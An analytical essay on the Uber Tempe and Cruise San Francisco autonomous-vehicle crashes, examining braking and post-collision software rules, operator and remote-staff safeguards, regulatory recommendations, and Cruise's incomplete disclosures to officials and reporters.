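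Uber's best reply is that the operator would brake in the meantime. If an operator reliably handles nine real emergencies out of ten, the ADS's braking matters only in the tenth, and *D* falls from 100 to 10. That would raise the threshold from 2 percent to 2 ÷ 12, or about 17 percent, and make suppression much easier to defend.

But one second is too short for a person who starts reacting when suppression begins. Exponent's analysis, which Cruise filed, cites research in which attentive drivers took an average of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to hazards they expected. Because the system gave no alert when the pause began, the operator could help only if she had already noticed the pedestrian. The pause gave the software time to verify the alarm, but it was of little use for handing control to the operator.

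Uber could also have had the ADS brake gently, within its ordinary jerk limit, while it checked whether the hazard was real. If it was real, the car would already have been braking. If the alarm proved false after one second, the car would have lost ½ × 5 m/s³ × (1 s)² = 2.5 meters per second, or about 5.6 mph. The driver behind would have noticed, but the slowdown would have been far less disruptive than an emergency stop.

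### Braking for a crash that is going to happen anyway

Uber's refusal to brake hard merely to soften an impact is much harder to defend than the pause.

In the calculation above, *D* is the harm of hitting someone without braking minus the harm of hitting them after braking. The car's kinetic energy is a crude stand-in for harm. It rises with the square of speed, so slowing an impact from 40 mph to 10 mph removes 15/16 of it, or about 94 percent. If preventing the collision entirely is worth 100 units, slowing it this much is worth 94, and the threshold for braking rises only slightly, from 2 ÷ 102 to 2 ÷ 96. Uber's rule, however, assigned no value to this reduction, because the car would still hit the pedestrian.

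Concern about false alarms doesn't justify Uber's rule of withholding hard braking when the ADS predicted that it couldn't stop in time. An unnecessary stop does the same harm whatever the ADS predicts. The ADS had also already checked for a second, so an alarm that was still active was more likely to be real than when the second began, which strengthened the case for braking hard.

The NTSB made a similar distinction. It wrote that briefly suppressing a planned motion "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", because false alarms and missed objects are expected in a system under development. It objected to combining that pause with the decision not to use emergency braking to soften an impact, which it considered a loss of protection.

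A short pause before braking could be a reasonable choice for a test car with many false alarms and a dependable operator, though Uber's was long for the time available. Refusing to brake hard when braking could only reduce the speed of the crash, not prevent it, was a mistake on any plausible set of numbers, and Uber could have calculated this before it put a car on the road.

### Moving after a collision

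The same reasoning applies to a robotaxi that has just hit something. Let *q* be the probability that a person is trapped under the car or so close that moving would injure them. Let *M* be the harm of moving if someone is there, and *B* the harm of blocking the road if nobody is. The car should stay where it is when

*q* × *M* > (1 − *q*) × *B*

If dragging a person is 100 times as bad as blocking a lane for ten minutes, the car should stay put whenever the chance that someone is under it exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1 percent.

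That threshold is already easy to meet for a car that has hit something it is treating as a person. Most people hit by the side of a car probably don't end up under it, but a cyclist who falls against the side can slide under the rear wheel, and an estimate of the point of impact can be wrong. Both possibilities count toward *q*, and together they need to total only about one case in a hundred.

A driverless taxi has a third choice, which is to wait briefly while a remote operator examines the cameras. Suppose this takes 30 seconds. That is a twentieth of ten minutes, so the wait counts as about 0.05 units. Suppose also that the operator would notice a trapped person only half the time. Waiting is still worthwhile if *q* × 0.5 × 100 exceeds about 0.05, which happens when *q* is above one in a thousand. A better operator or a quicker look would lower that threshold.

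In San Francisco, waiting a few more seconds would have let the remote staff connect before the car moved, and waiting perhaps half a minute would have let them look properly. These short times strongly support Koopman's conclusion that a brief wait is justified after a detected collision "regardless of public pressure to minimize road disruptions".

Cruise's choice to have the car pull over after a collision is harder to excuse than Uber's pause before braking, because a stopped car can usually wait and still pull over half a minute later. At 43 mph, a car approaching a pedestrian loses most of its options within a second, so its designers have to accept some risk of either braking for a false alarm or braking too late.

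The strongest objection is that staying put can be dangerous too. A stopped car on a fast road may cause another crash, and one that blocks a fire engine may lead to a death somewhere else. NHTSA concluded from its review of immobilized Cruise cars that the risk depends heavily on where the car has stopped and how visible it is, for example whether its hazard lights came on automatically. None of the incidents it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury. However, the review might not have captured harm to a patient who waited longer for an ambulance, the kind of harm that worried the city's emergency crews.

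Blocking a lane does some harm, and in some places that could justify moving fairly soon. On the San Francisco street, where the speed limit was 25 mph, it is hard to see how it could have justified moving within a twentieth of a second of stopping. Cruise could also have limited the pullover maneuver to sensor faults and collisions with other vehicles, where a person is unlikely to be under the car. This would probably have preserved most of the maneuver's benefit to traffic.

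### Whether the companies could have foreseen the danger

Some of Cruise's staff thought the San Francisco crash was too strange to have planned for. According to one internal comment quoted by Koopman, it "would not be reasonable to expect" the Nissan to speed up and hit the pedestrian, and the pedestrian then to flip over it into Cruise's lane. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, called the crash an "extremely rare event" and an "edge case".

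Koopman replies that developers' sense of which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. He means hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could hurt someone, estimate how likely and severe each one is, and resolve each before it happens on the road. He also regards the scenario as foreseeable, since cars do hit pedestrians and throw them into other lanes.

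His reply is stronger for the dragging than for the first impact. To prevent the dragging, Cruise only had to ask what would happen if the car pulled over with somebody underneath it. The staff were describing how the woman got there, by tumbling over the roof of a Nissan, which was indeed bizarre. But people can also get under a car in many ordinary ways, such as tripping off a curb or falling from a bicycle, and the pullover rule was dangerous in all of these cases.

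Rarity is also a weak defense. After the crash, Cruise searched its historical driving data and ran extensive simulations to estimate how often the problem might recur. It found that a collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. If the 950 recalled cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 47.5 million miles, and the estimate would imply anything from one such collision every two years to almost five a year, all from a single flaw in one part of the software.

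The review took Cruise about three weeks. Its engineers knew what to look for, so they might not have found the flaw as quickly beforehand. But the review shows that Cruise had the data and tools to study the question. Koopman notes that nobody outside the company knows whether Cruise had identified the risk and accepted it or had never listed it. The failure could therefore have been either bad judgment about a known danger or a gap in the analysis.

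Uber had even less reason to be surprised by a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, although a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road at that spot was unusual. By the time of the crash, its fleet had traveled the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Operators told NTSB investigators that they occasionally met people crossing midblock. Uber's training prepared operators for jaywalkers, but its software had no explicit goal for that situation.

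### What the companies changed

Engineers learn from accidents, so a better rule adopted after a crash doesn't prove that the old one was unreasonable. It does show whether the obstacles the company cited were as hard to overcome as it had believed.

When Uber returned to public roads on December 20, 2018, nine months after the Tempe crash, it had changed most of the behavior at issue. The NTSB describes these technical changes:

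| Before the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|
| One second of action suppression in an emergency | No suppression |
| No maximum braking merely to soften an impact | Emergency braking even if it can only soften the impact |
| Jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | Jerk limit of 20 m/s³ |
| Tracking history discarded when the label changed | Tracking history kept |
| No goal of crossing for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk | Crossing midblock is a possible goal |
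| Volvo's automatic emergency braking off while the ADS drove | Volvo's automatic emergency braking on at all times |

The last change reveals the most about Uber's original reasons. Uber and Volvo had cited radar interference and the lack of a rule for which system's braking commands took priority. Uber solved the first problem by moving its own radars to a different frequency, and the two companies solved the second by agreeing on when each system would take priority. The conflicts were real, but the companies could fix them in months once they had a strong enough reason.

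Uber first shortened the action suppression pause to less than a second and tested the effect, then removed the pause entirely. The company reported no increase in false alarms or in hard braking caused by them. On its face, this suggests the fear behind the rule was exaggerated.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Uber was by then testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters. At Uber's maximum braking of 7 m/s², a car needs about 29 feet to stop from 25 mph but about 95 feet from 45 mph, the old top speed in Tempe. A slower car therefore has a much smaller area in which a phantom obstacle can set off an emergency, and a false stop does less damage. Uber had also improved its perception and prediction, which should have reduced false alarms by itself. The result shows that the newer software could do without suppression at low speed,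 but not that the March 2018 software could have done so at 45 mph.

Even so, the changes show a fairly clear difference between the parts of Uber's design. Uber needed better software and a cautious trial before it could safely drop the pause, but it did not need either one to recognize that a slower impact is better than a fast one.

Cruise's recall was narrower than Uber's repair, updating only the subsystem that detects collisions and chooses a response. Cruise installed the update on its supervised test fleet and promised to install it on the driverless cars before they returned to service. The company said it was filing the recall "in an abundance of caution" and called the crash a "singular incident", which seems inconsistent with its own estimate of how often the problem could recur. Unlike Uber, which reported on false alarms, Cruise published no data on how the new software behaved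 after other collisions.

### Guidance on moving after a collision

No federal rule specified the right behavior for either company's vehicles. NHTSA's voluntary automated vehicles policy of September 2017 listed twelve safety elements for developers to address, including fallback to a minimal risk condition and the behavior of an automated driving system after a crash. But the NTSB criticized the policy for offering little specific information on how to achieve these goals.

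The term "minimal risk condition" didn't settle the question either. Arizona's March 2018 executive order described it as a "reasonably safe state", such as bringing the vehicle to a complete stop. That wording could have covered both the Cruise car's first stop and its last. Koopman warns developers not to treat pulling over as a strategy for every situation.

The federal investigation of Cruise ended without settling whether its cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. NHTSA had opened it in October 2023 to answer that question and analyzed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five of those incidents were collisions, and three caused injuries. In all five, the car had taken some action to avoid the pedestrian. The recall dealt only with what the software did after a collision.

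NHTSA closed the case in January 2025. It cited the recall and noted that Cruise had gone out of business and no longer had any software on public roads. Its closing summary sets no general standard for when a robotaxi that has hit someone may move again.

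## Whether the fault lay in the rules or in the safeguards around them

Companies put a person inside a test vehicle because they expect the software to make mistakes. They can therefore defend a flawed driving rule by arguing that something else will catch the failure. If the software misjudges a pedestrian, the operator brakes, and if the operator misses her too, a second person or a separate braking system intervenes. The NTSB accepted this principle, judging the risk of Uber's software by the protections around it and calling each one a "layer of safety redundancy".

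Suppose the software mishandles one pedestrian in 1,000, the operator fails to step in one time in ten, and a separate emergency brake fails to prevent the collision one time in two. If these failures are unrelated, the car hits one pedestrian in 1,000 × 10 × 2 = 20,000. Now suppose the company switches off the emergency brake and the operator looks away a third of the time. The car hits about one pedestrian in 3,000, although the software is no worse.

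These numbers are invented, and multiplying them is valid only if the layers fail independently. At Uber, most of the protection depended on one person's attention. At Cruise, the car could start moving before the remote staff could connect.

### The operator as the main safeguard

Besides being ready to take over in an emergency, Rafaela Vasquez had to watch how Uber's software behaved and report unusual events on a tablet mounted over the car's center screen.

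Vasquez looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. In roughly the last three minutes, she looked down seven times for at least three seconds each. She last looked down about six seconds before impact and kept looking down for five, so she missed nearly everything that happened after the software first detected the pedestrian.

Her inattention also weakens the case for action suppression, the one-second pause before emergency braking. In the earlier example, the operator missed 10 emergencies in 100, which raised the threshold for braking to about 17 percent. If the operator misses 34 in 100, the software's braking avoids 34 units of harm instead of 10, and the threshold falls to 2 ÷ 36, or about 6 percent.

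The NTSB linked the Uber operator's distraction to automation complacency and cited research that found the same effect in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes. People are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so improving the software can make an operator more likely to miss the failures that remain.

In principle, better software can lead to more crashes if the operator becomes less attentive as it improves. Suppose early software fails in one encounter in 100, and a wary operator misses 2 percent of the failures. Two encounters in 10,000 then end badly. If the software improves to one failure in 1,000 encounters, but the operator relaxes and misses a third of the failures, more than three in 10,000 end badly.

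Uber's operators rarely saw a test car hit anything while the software was driving. The company recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. The test car struck something in only two, and in one of those the operator had already taken control to avoid an oncoming vehicle. Operators must have seen more software mistakes than these, because the count leaves out the ones they corrected in time.

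People driving their own cars also become complacent about automation. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to a Senate committee as the NTSB's chairman, Sumwalt (2019) called drivers "poor at monitoring automation". The NTSB had found inattention and overreliance on automation behind crashes of Tesla cars in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. Those drivers stopped watching even though their own lives were at risk. In 2017, after the Florida crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to develop better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged. Uber wasn't one of those carmakers, but the warning was public, and Uber began sending its operators out alone that same year.

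Complacency doesn't explain everything Vasquez did, however. About 15 minutes before the drive started, she moved a phone from her backpack to the center console. Her account was streaming a television show from 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road. Automated driving on that trip could not have made her complacent by then, because it had not started. If complacency played a part, it more likely built up over the 73 times she had completed the route, until looking away seemed safe.

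### How Uber thinned the layers

When Vasquez began her training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test vehicle. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, while an "event tagger" in the passenger seat used a laptop to follow the car's path and note anything unusual. Uber merged the two jobs in September and October 2017, after installing the tablet, which made the notes simpler. The company told the NTSB that this was an operational decision and that it allowed Uber to run more test vehicles. Vasquez had started as a tagger and switched to training as a sole operator on October 25, less than five months before the crash.

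The NTSB objected that a lone operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet. That concern is reasonable, but it can't explain this crash, because Vasquez had not touched the tablet for 19 minutes. The NTSB also thought a second person could have spotted the hazard, but a tagger with a laptop may not have been watching the road. Its argument that a colleague reminds the operator of her duties is more convincing, because Vasquez probably would not have looked down for 26 seconds at a stretch with a coworker in the next seat.

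Uber could have used its cameras to impose some of the same discipline. Managers said they spot-checked videos of operators infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these reviews caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban. Uber kept records only of violations, so the number of checks is unknown, but it knew that phone use extended beyond one careless employee.

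Uber classed using a phone while operating a vehicle as a critical violation, which was supposed to result in dismissal, but it fired nine of the 18 and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash.

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, but had no experience doing so. Uber switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking (AEB) because of radar and braking conflicts, suppressed its own emergency braking because of false alarms, and removed the second operator because the tablet had simplified the work. Each decision made the car more dependent on the same person watching the road, so Uber needed someone to consider its safeguards together.

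Of these protections, only Volvo's AEB would have worked without an attentive person or Uber's own software. Federal safety standards did not require AEB, so no regulation prevented Uber from switching it off.

The test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and jaywalkers were an ordinary part of that testing. Operators met them "routinely" according to one passage of the NTSB report and "occasionally" according to another.

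Uber's best defense is that its operator training was the safeguard. Trainees practiced with motorized dummies on a closed course and learned to scan for jaywalkers. The plan was coherent for an unfinished system, but it relied on operators to compensate for a known weakness in the software, and Uber rarely checked whether they were paying attention.

### Whether the operator was the real cause

There is strong evidence that Vasquez could have prevented the death. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez was also breaking a rule that Uber taught its operators in their first week. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

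Unlike an ordinary driver, an operator must judge whether the car is about to deal with the pedestrian by itself. Uber told operators to step in only when a collision was truly imminent, and not merely because the software had mislabeled something, which encouraged them to wait. By the arithmetic above, an attentive person had about 2.7 seconds after leaving the curve to notice the pedestrian and brake. If noticing and reacting took 1.5 seconds, she could have waited about 1.2 seconds to see what the car would do. That was enough time, but an operator who trusted the software could easily have used it up.

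The finding about an attentive operator also doesn't make the braking rules harmless. Uber's design suppressed braking without alerting the operator, so it depended on the operator paying attention but did nothing to ensure this.

Vasquez did respond to alerts. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. But suppression began only 1.2 seconds before impact, so an alert then would probably have come too late. A useful alert had to come earlier, when she stopped watching the road.

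After the crash, Uber installed a system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. The NTSB doesn't give the exact delay. With a three-second delay, the chime would have sounded about three seconds before impact in Tempe. If Vasquez had taken 1.5 seconds to react, she could have started braking 1.5 seconds before impact, just ahead of the last moment when full braking could have stopped the car (about 1.2 seconds before impact). With a four-second delay, she could only have reduced the force of the impact.

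The system would also have detected that she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the first lap, early enough for a supervisor to call her before the crash.

Uber also put a second person back in each car and cut the limit on time in the driver's seat from ten hours per shift to four. These changes make it hard to treat Vasquez's inattention as the whole explanation. She failed to do her job, and Uber had ample reason to expect that some operators would fail. A more careful operator might well have saved the pedestrian that night, but the next operator would still have been working alone and unmonitored.

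### Cruise's remote staff connected too late

Cruise had no safety driver in the car, and Koopman notes that it also had no one supervising the car continuously from a distance. Its remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car after the collision, so they could not have slowed it beforehand.

The staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over, and it stopped for good at 8.8 seconds. If they had had a button that stopped the car instantly, and had pressed it 1.5 seconds after connecting at the five-second mark, the woman would have been dragged roughly seven feet less than the actual 20, given the car's average speed of about three feet per second. In practice, the button would have spared her less, because the video seems to have reached the staff with a slight delay.

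Remote assistance was not much of a safeguard against the pullover rule, because the rule left no time for it to work. It could have been a good one if the rule had made the car wait, so the fault lay fairly clearly with the rule.

Even an inattentive person in the driver's seat would probably have done much better than the Cruise car did after the impact. In Tempe, Vasquez looked up about a second before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The Cruise car started its second movement more than 1.7 seconds after impact. A collision gets a distracted person's attention, so a safety driver could have been fairly reliable protection against a bad rule for what the car does next, though poor protection against the first impact.

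### What the remote staff saw and the response team did not know

In interview notes in the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise (2024) filed with its California regulator, one remote operator recalled that "You could see and hear the bumps", and another that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Koopman concludes that the remote staff seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. That may slightly overstate what they knew, since a person can hear bumps and watch a car pull over without realizing that someone is underneath it. But together the staff had seen enough for someone to work out what had happened.

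The people managing Cruise's response needed about six hours to do so. The times below come from Quinn Emanuel's report and Koopman's reconstruction.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:29 p.m. | The car hit the woman, and remote staff connected |
| 9:32 p.m. | The car sent remote staff a 14-second video that did not include the dragging |
| 9:37 p.m. | Emergency crews arrived and asked remote staff, through the car, to keep it still |
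| 9:49 p.m. | Cruise's incident response team rated the crash "Sev-1", a minor collision |
| 10:17 p.m. | Contractors reached the scene and saw blood and skin on the road |
| 11:31 p.m. | Cruise raised the rating to "Sev-0", a major collision with an injury |
| 2:14 a.m. | The full video became available, but nobody received a notification |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman under it |
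| 6:28 a.m. | Staff received a link to the full video |

The "minor" rating is hard to understand. By then, emergency crews had been at the scene for 12 minutes and had asked for the car to stay in place while they freed the woman. Quinn Emanuel traces the word to the remote staff, but Koopman points out that the firm's account gives no indication that Cruise spoke with the contractors handling the car until much later. He suggests they may have exchanged messages instead, and calls the initial rating unexplained.

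The rating affected who heard about the crash. About 20 people joined the first online response, and Cruise paged up to 200 more when it raised the rating an hour and 42 minutes later.

Evidence from the street also reached the response team slowly. One contractor took more than 100 photos and videos, including some of a trail of blood that showed how far the car had traveled after the impact. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise had him bring his phone to its offices instead of posting the images in the usual channel, and he believed this was meant to protect the woman's privacy. The images reached the company's incident database at 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 a.m. onward, but its records don't show who looked at the photos.

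Until the full video arrived, the response team mostly relied on the 14-second clip. It clearly showed the Nissan hitting the woman, and the discussion soon turned to correcting press reports that blamed Cruise. The remote assistance center had held evidence of the dragging since the crash, but apparently nobody there passed it on before an engineer, Matthew Wood, looked through the center's data. Koopman recommends that companies script these handovers, specify what information remote staff must pass on, and log it.

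A better handover couldn't have stopped the dragging, which ended within nine seconds, but it could have protected other people, because the rest of Cruise's driverless cars were still on the road with the same software.

### The decision to keep the fleet running

At a 12:40 p.m. meeting on October 3, engineers and safety staff showed senior leaders a chart of the car's second movement. They asked whether to ground the fleet until Cruise had a "hot fix", a quick, targeted repair. Quinn Emanuel reports that Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided the data did not justify a shutdown, given the cars' overall driving and safety records.

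By Cruise's count, its cars had driven more than five million miles. That is useful evidence about common problems, but very little evidence about a flaw that, by Cruise's own later estimate, might cause a serious collision once in 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet could easily drive five million miles without encountering it. The engineers had also brought the leaders evidence that a Cruise car could start driving with a person underneath it, since one had just done so.

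The rarity of the flaw counts in Vogt and West's favor over a short period. If the fleet drove another million miles in the three weeks before California suspended its driverless permits, the chance of another such collision was about 1 to 10 percent by Cruise's estimate. Some companies might accept that risk for a few weeks. But Cruise did not have the estimate on October 3, so its leaders were accepting a risk that nobody had measured. Koopman argues that a company should stand down its fleet after a crash this serious, and even a few days' pause would have given the engineers time to find out how common the problem was.

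Cruise's leaders also disbanded the crisis response that evening, less than 24 hours after the crash. Some employees proposed that a smaller group keep meeting, and the chief legal officer supported the idea, but nobody set one up.

The hot fix the engineers had in mind was meant to help cars detect pedestrians underneath them or outside the area very close to them. That is a difficult perception problem, and waiting for a solution could have kept the fleet parked for a long time. It would probably have taken Cruise much less time to introduce a temporary ban on moving after any detected collision.

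## What the companies told regulators and the public

Government officials knew too little about Uber's car before the Tempe crash and about Cruise's car after the San Francisco crash. No rule had required Uber to show anyone in government how its car would respond to an emergency. Cruise had to report its crash to NHTSA within a day, but it described only the first impact and left out that the car then dragged the pedestrian.

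### Before the Tempe crash

Arizona had no process for reviewing test plans when Uber's car killed the pedestrian, and the federal government only invited companies to publish a safety self-assessment. By November 2019, 16 manufacturers had provided one, according to The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019). Ensar Becic, an NTSB investigator, said some were fairly detailed and others "read like marketing brochures".

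The NTSB wanted officials to examine a company's safeguards before its cars reached public roads. In letters sent that December, the NTSB (2019) made six recommendations. Their status is given below as of September 2024, based on the NTSB's online summary, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

| Number | Recipient | Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing an ADS on public roads | No closure listed |
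| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate the self-assessments and determine whether the safeguards are appropriate, including the monitoring of operators | No closure listed |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing the risk of crashes and inattentive operators | No closure listed |
| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have experts evaluate each application before the state grants a permit | No closure listed |
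| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the same two measures as Arizona | Closed December 15, 2020 |
| H-19-52 | Uber's Advanced Technologies Group | Finish setting up a safety management system | Closed April 26, 2024 |

The NTSB can close a recommendation that the recipient hasn't carried out, and its summary gives no reason for either closure. By the time it closed the recommendation to Uber, another developer had acquired Uber's Advanced Technologies Group.

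The recommendation that Arizona require an application comes closest to addressing the faults in Uber's design. Applicants would have to plan for inattentive operators and include measures to "prevent crashes or mitigate crash severity". When Uber's car could no longer stop in time, it sounded an alert and slowed down gently, and an official applying that standard would have had good reason to ask about this behavior.

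NHTSA rejected both of the NTSB's recommendations in March 2020. NHTSA (2020) wrote that it knew of no consensus among developers about how to evaluate safety self-assessment reports for safety. It called the voluntary approach "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety, and promised to reconsider once there was more agreement.

The lack of an agreed standard is a fair reason not to grade the self-assessments but a weaker reason not to collect them, because NHTSA could have used them to learn what developers were doing. Even a mandatory self-assessment might not have exposed Uber's braking rules, though, because NHTSA requests only summary information in its template. Uber could have truthfully described its handling of emergencies without mentioning that its car would wait one second before braking.

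Cruise's experience in California also suggests that permits offer limited protection. Two state agencies had authorized its driverless service, and its cars still operated on public roads with the pullover rule. The DMV requires driverless cars to be able to reach a minimal risk condition, which its regulations define as "a low-risk operating condition". A plan to pull over after a collision could easily appear to meet that requirement unless a reviewer asked what would happen if someone were under the car.

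### What Cruise knew before it briefed anyone

Cruise had the essential facts hours before its first meeting with a government official. At 3:45 a.m. on October 3, the engineer Matthew Wood wrote in an online channel of 77 employees that the car had stopped and then driven forward another one to two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian had been under the car while it moved, and Wood replied, "I believe so."

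Cruise staff discussed the dragging at a crisis meeting at 6:00 a.m. They received the full video of the crash, 45 seconds long with nine camera views, at 6:28 a.m., and senior leaders discussed the dragging at a meeting at 6:45 a.m. According to the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise filed with the CPUC, 109 people attended one or both meetings, not counting staff who joined from five conference rooms. The first official briefing began at 10:05 a.m.

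Cruise as a company knew about the dragging, but it had not made sure that everyone who spoke for it that day did. Prashanthi Raman, a vice president of government affairs, is on the attendance list for the 6:00 a.m. meeting, but told Quinn Emanuel that she was unaware of the dragging when she briefed the mayor's office. Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, said he didn't know about it when he went into the DMV meeting and didn't learn of it there.

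### What Cruise told reporters

Cruise had a legitimate complaint about the first news stories. Many blamed its car and left out the Nissan, as did a San Francisco Fire Department news release. To correct them, Cruise's communications staff showed reporters a 21-second video that included the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the Cruise car reached her.

Cruise also gave reporters a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The car did stop, but it moved again a twentieth of a second later. The staff who drafted the statement, shortly after midnight, did not know this.

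By the 6:45 a.m. meeting, Cruise's leaders knew the statement was misleading. They discussed correcting the company's public account but decided against it. According to one participant, they reasoned that Cruise would "lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". Another employee said the leaders were leaning toward not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner".

Cruise staff kept showing the shortened video and repeating the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon. CNBC, ABC News and Engadget published versions of the line. On October 5, a Forbes reporter asked Cruise about a claim by Aaron Peskin, president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, that the car had dragged the woman 20 feet. Cruise chose not to answer. Forbes published the claim the next day, apparently the first public report of the dragging. Cruise didn't drop the "complete stop" line until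 October 13, after one of its lawyers objected.

Cruise kept giving reporters a statement that its leaders knew would mislead them. This is the clearest case of a deliberate omission in Quinn Emanuel's report. Aaron McLear, the vice president of communications, argued that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press", but even if that is right, it only justifies saying nothing.

Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, selected an even shorter video, a four-second clip of the Nissan's impact, partly to avoid showing the woman's injuries. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise showed this clip to regulators. Cruise could have spared the public those images and still described the second movement in a sentence.

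### What officials heard on October 3

Cruise planned to play the full video at its briefings, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions, but it did not plan to point out the dragging.

| Time | Audience | Video | Did the dragging come up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | The mayor's transportation adviser | Full video, with connection problems | No |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | Full video, interrupted | No |
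| 11:30 a.m. | The DMV and the California Highway Patrol | Disputed | No |
| About 12:30 p.m. | The CPUC, by telephone | None; the parties dispute whether Cruise offered it | No |
| 3:30 p.m. | San Francisco's transportation agency, police and fire department | Full video, several times without problems | Yes, after officials asked |

Notes from the team's preparation for the NHTSA meeting record deputy general counsel Alicia Fenrick's view that the second movement was the "Biggest issue candidly". The team expected a question about it and drafted an answer.

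Wood played the video from his home computer, and it kept freezing or going blank. At least two participants recalled that he also paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Afterward, a Cruise lawyer wrote to a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again and that NHTSA would probably have questions once it received the complete version. Cruise sent that version at 1:40 p.m. but didn't explain what was in it.

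In an email before the meeting, NHTSA requested information on how the car had controlled its movement before the crash "and following impact". A complete answer had to include the pullover, yet Quinn Emanuel attributes the silence about it partly to a lack of questions from the agency.

NHTSA also asked during the meeting whether remote staff and the car's sensors could detect that the pedestrian was trapped, and Wood answered yes to both. His answer about the sensors was incomplete at best, because the software never classified or tracked the legs that the sensors detected.

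During the same discussion, Wood or an NHTSA official said that the last thing anyone would want was for the car to move with a pedestrian underneath. Participants disagree about who said it first. The remark was probably about the rescue, when emergency crews needed the car to stay still, but nobody from Cruise added that the car had already moved with the pedestrian underneath. Weeks later, Fenrick and a colleague were still discussing whether they needed to tell Bleich about the remark.

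### What the DMV saw

The DMV wrote in its suspension order that Cruise's footage "ended with the AV's initial stop following the hard-braking maneuver". Most of Cruise's participants who remembered the video told Quinn Emanuel that Wood had played the full version, but one agreed with the DMV.

The physical evidence doesn't settle which video Cruise showed the DMV at the meeting. The agenda linked to a 12-second clip, but the history in Wood's media player listed only the full video, and a forensic examination of his computer was inconclusive. On October 13, when Cruise showed the DMV a different recording, an official reportedly objected that it was not the one they had seen and asked for the "9 camera view". This seems to support Cruise, but according to Luu, who published detailed notes on Quinn Emanuel's report, the 12-second clip and a 14-second one also had nine views.

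The 12-second clip ended before the Cruise car hit the woman, so it does not match the DMV's description. The 14-second clip and a full video that failed partway through both match better. Quinn Emanuel thought it more likely that officials were shown the full video, but accepted that they might well have been unable to see the ending.

When the video played properly at the 3:30 p.m. meeting with city officials, a fire department official quickly asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again. A Cruise employee who was seeing the video for the first time described the second movement as a "jolt of lightning". If the DMV and Highway Patrol officials had seen the same ending clearly, one of them would probably have asked about it too. Some Cruise participants suggested that officials had looked away in shock, which is possible but unlikely to be true of all of them. Whichever file Wood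 opened, the DMV probably did not see the dragging, and Cruise did not mention it.

Some at Cruise apparently noticed that the DMV hadn't asked. Quinn Emanuel heard secondhand that one participant had said "we dodged a bullet" for that reason. Nobody at Cruise called the department back, and the company did not upload the full video to the DMV until October 13, ten days after sending the same file to NHTSA.

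The CPUC and Cruise disagree about what was said on a telephone call. Jose Alvarado, who handled Cruise's dealings with the commission, left the second movement out of his account of the crash, in line with the company's talking points. He said that he offered to show the video and that the commission's analyst, Ashlyn Kong, declined. Kong denied in a sworn declaration that he had offered. A comment Raman wrote on October 10, before the dispute began, supports Alvarado, though she may only have been repeating what he had told her. On October 19, Cruise sent the commission the full video with a written summary that mentioned the pullover but not the woman under the car.

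### The written reports to NHTSA

NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021, requires companies to report a crash that causes injury or property damage if the automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it. At the time of the San Francisco crash, Cruise had to report within a day and send updates after 10 and 30 days. Companies were instructed to describe in writing "the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

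Cruise filed its one-day report at 2:37 p.m. on October 3, nearly 11 hours after Wood's message. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging had written the draft, and Cruise's policies required Fenrick and the communications director to approve it. Staff edited the account of the first collision, changing "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed adding the second movement.

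Some employees later argued that the order covered only the collision itself. Quinn Emanuel rejected this reading, and so did the Cruise employee who had set up the company's reporting system and was on vacation at the time. The order's use of the word "post-crash" makes their reading very hard to defend.

The ten-day report repeated the omission because of a misunderstanding. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates, particularly about the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning that he had no news of her medical condition. The paralegal took this to mean that there were no updates at all, and told NHTSA so. He filed the report on October 10 according to Quinn Emanuel's main text, or October 11 according to its timeline as Luu summarizes it. Forbes had already published the claim about the dragging by either date.

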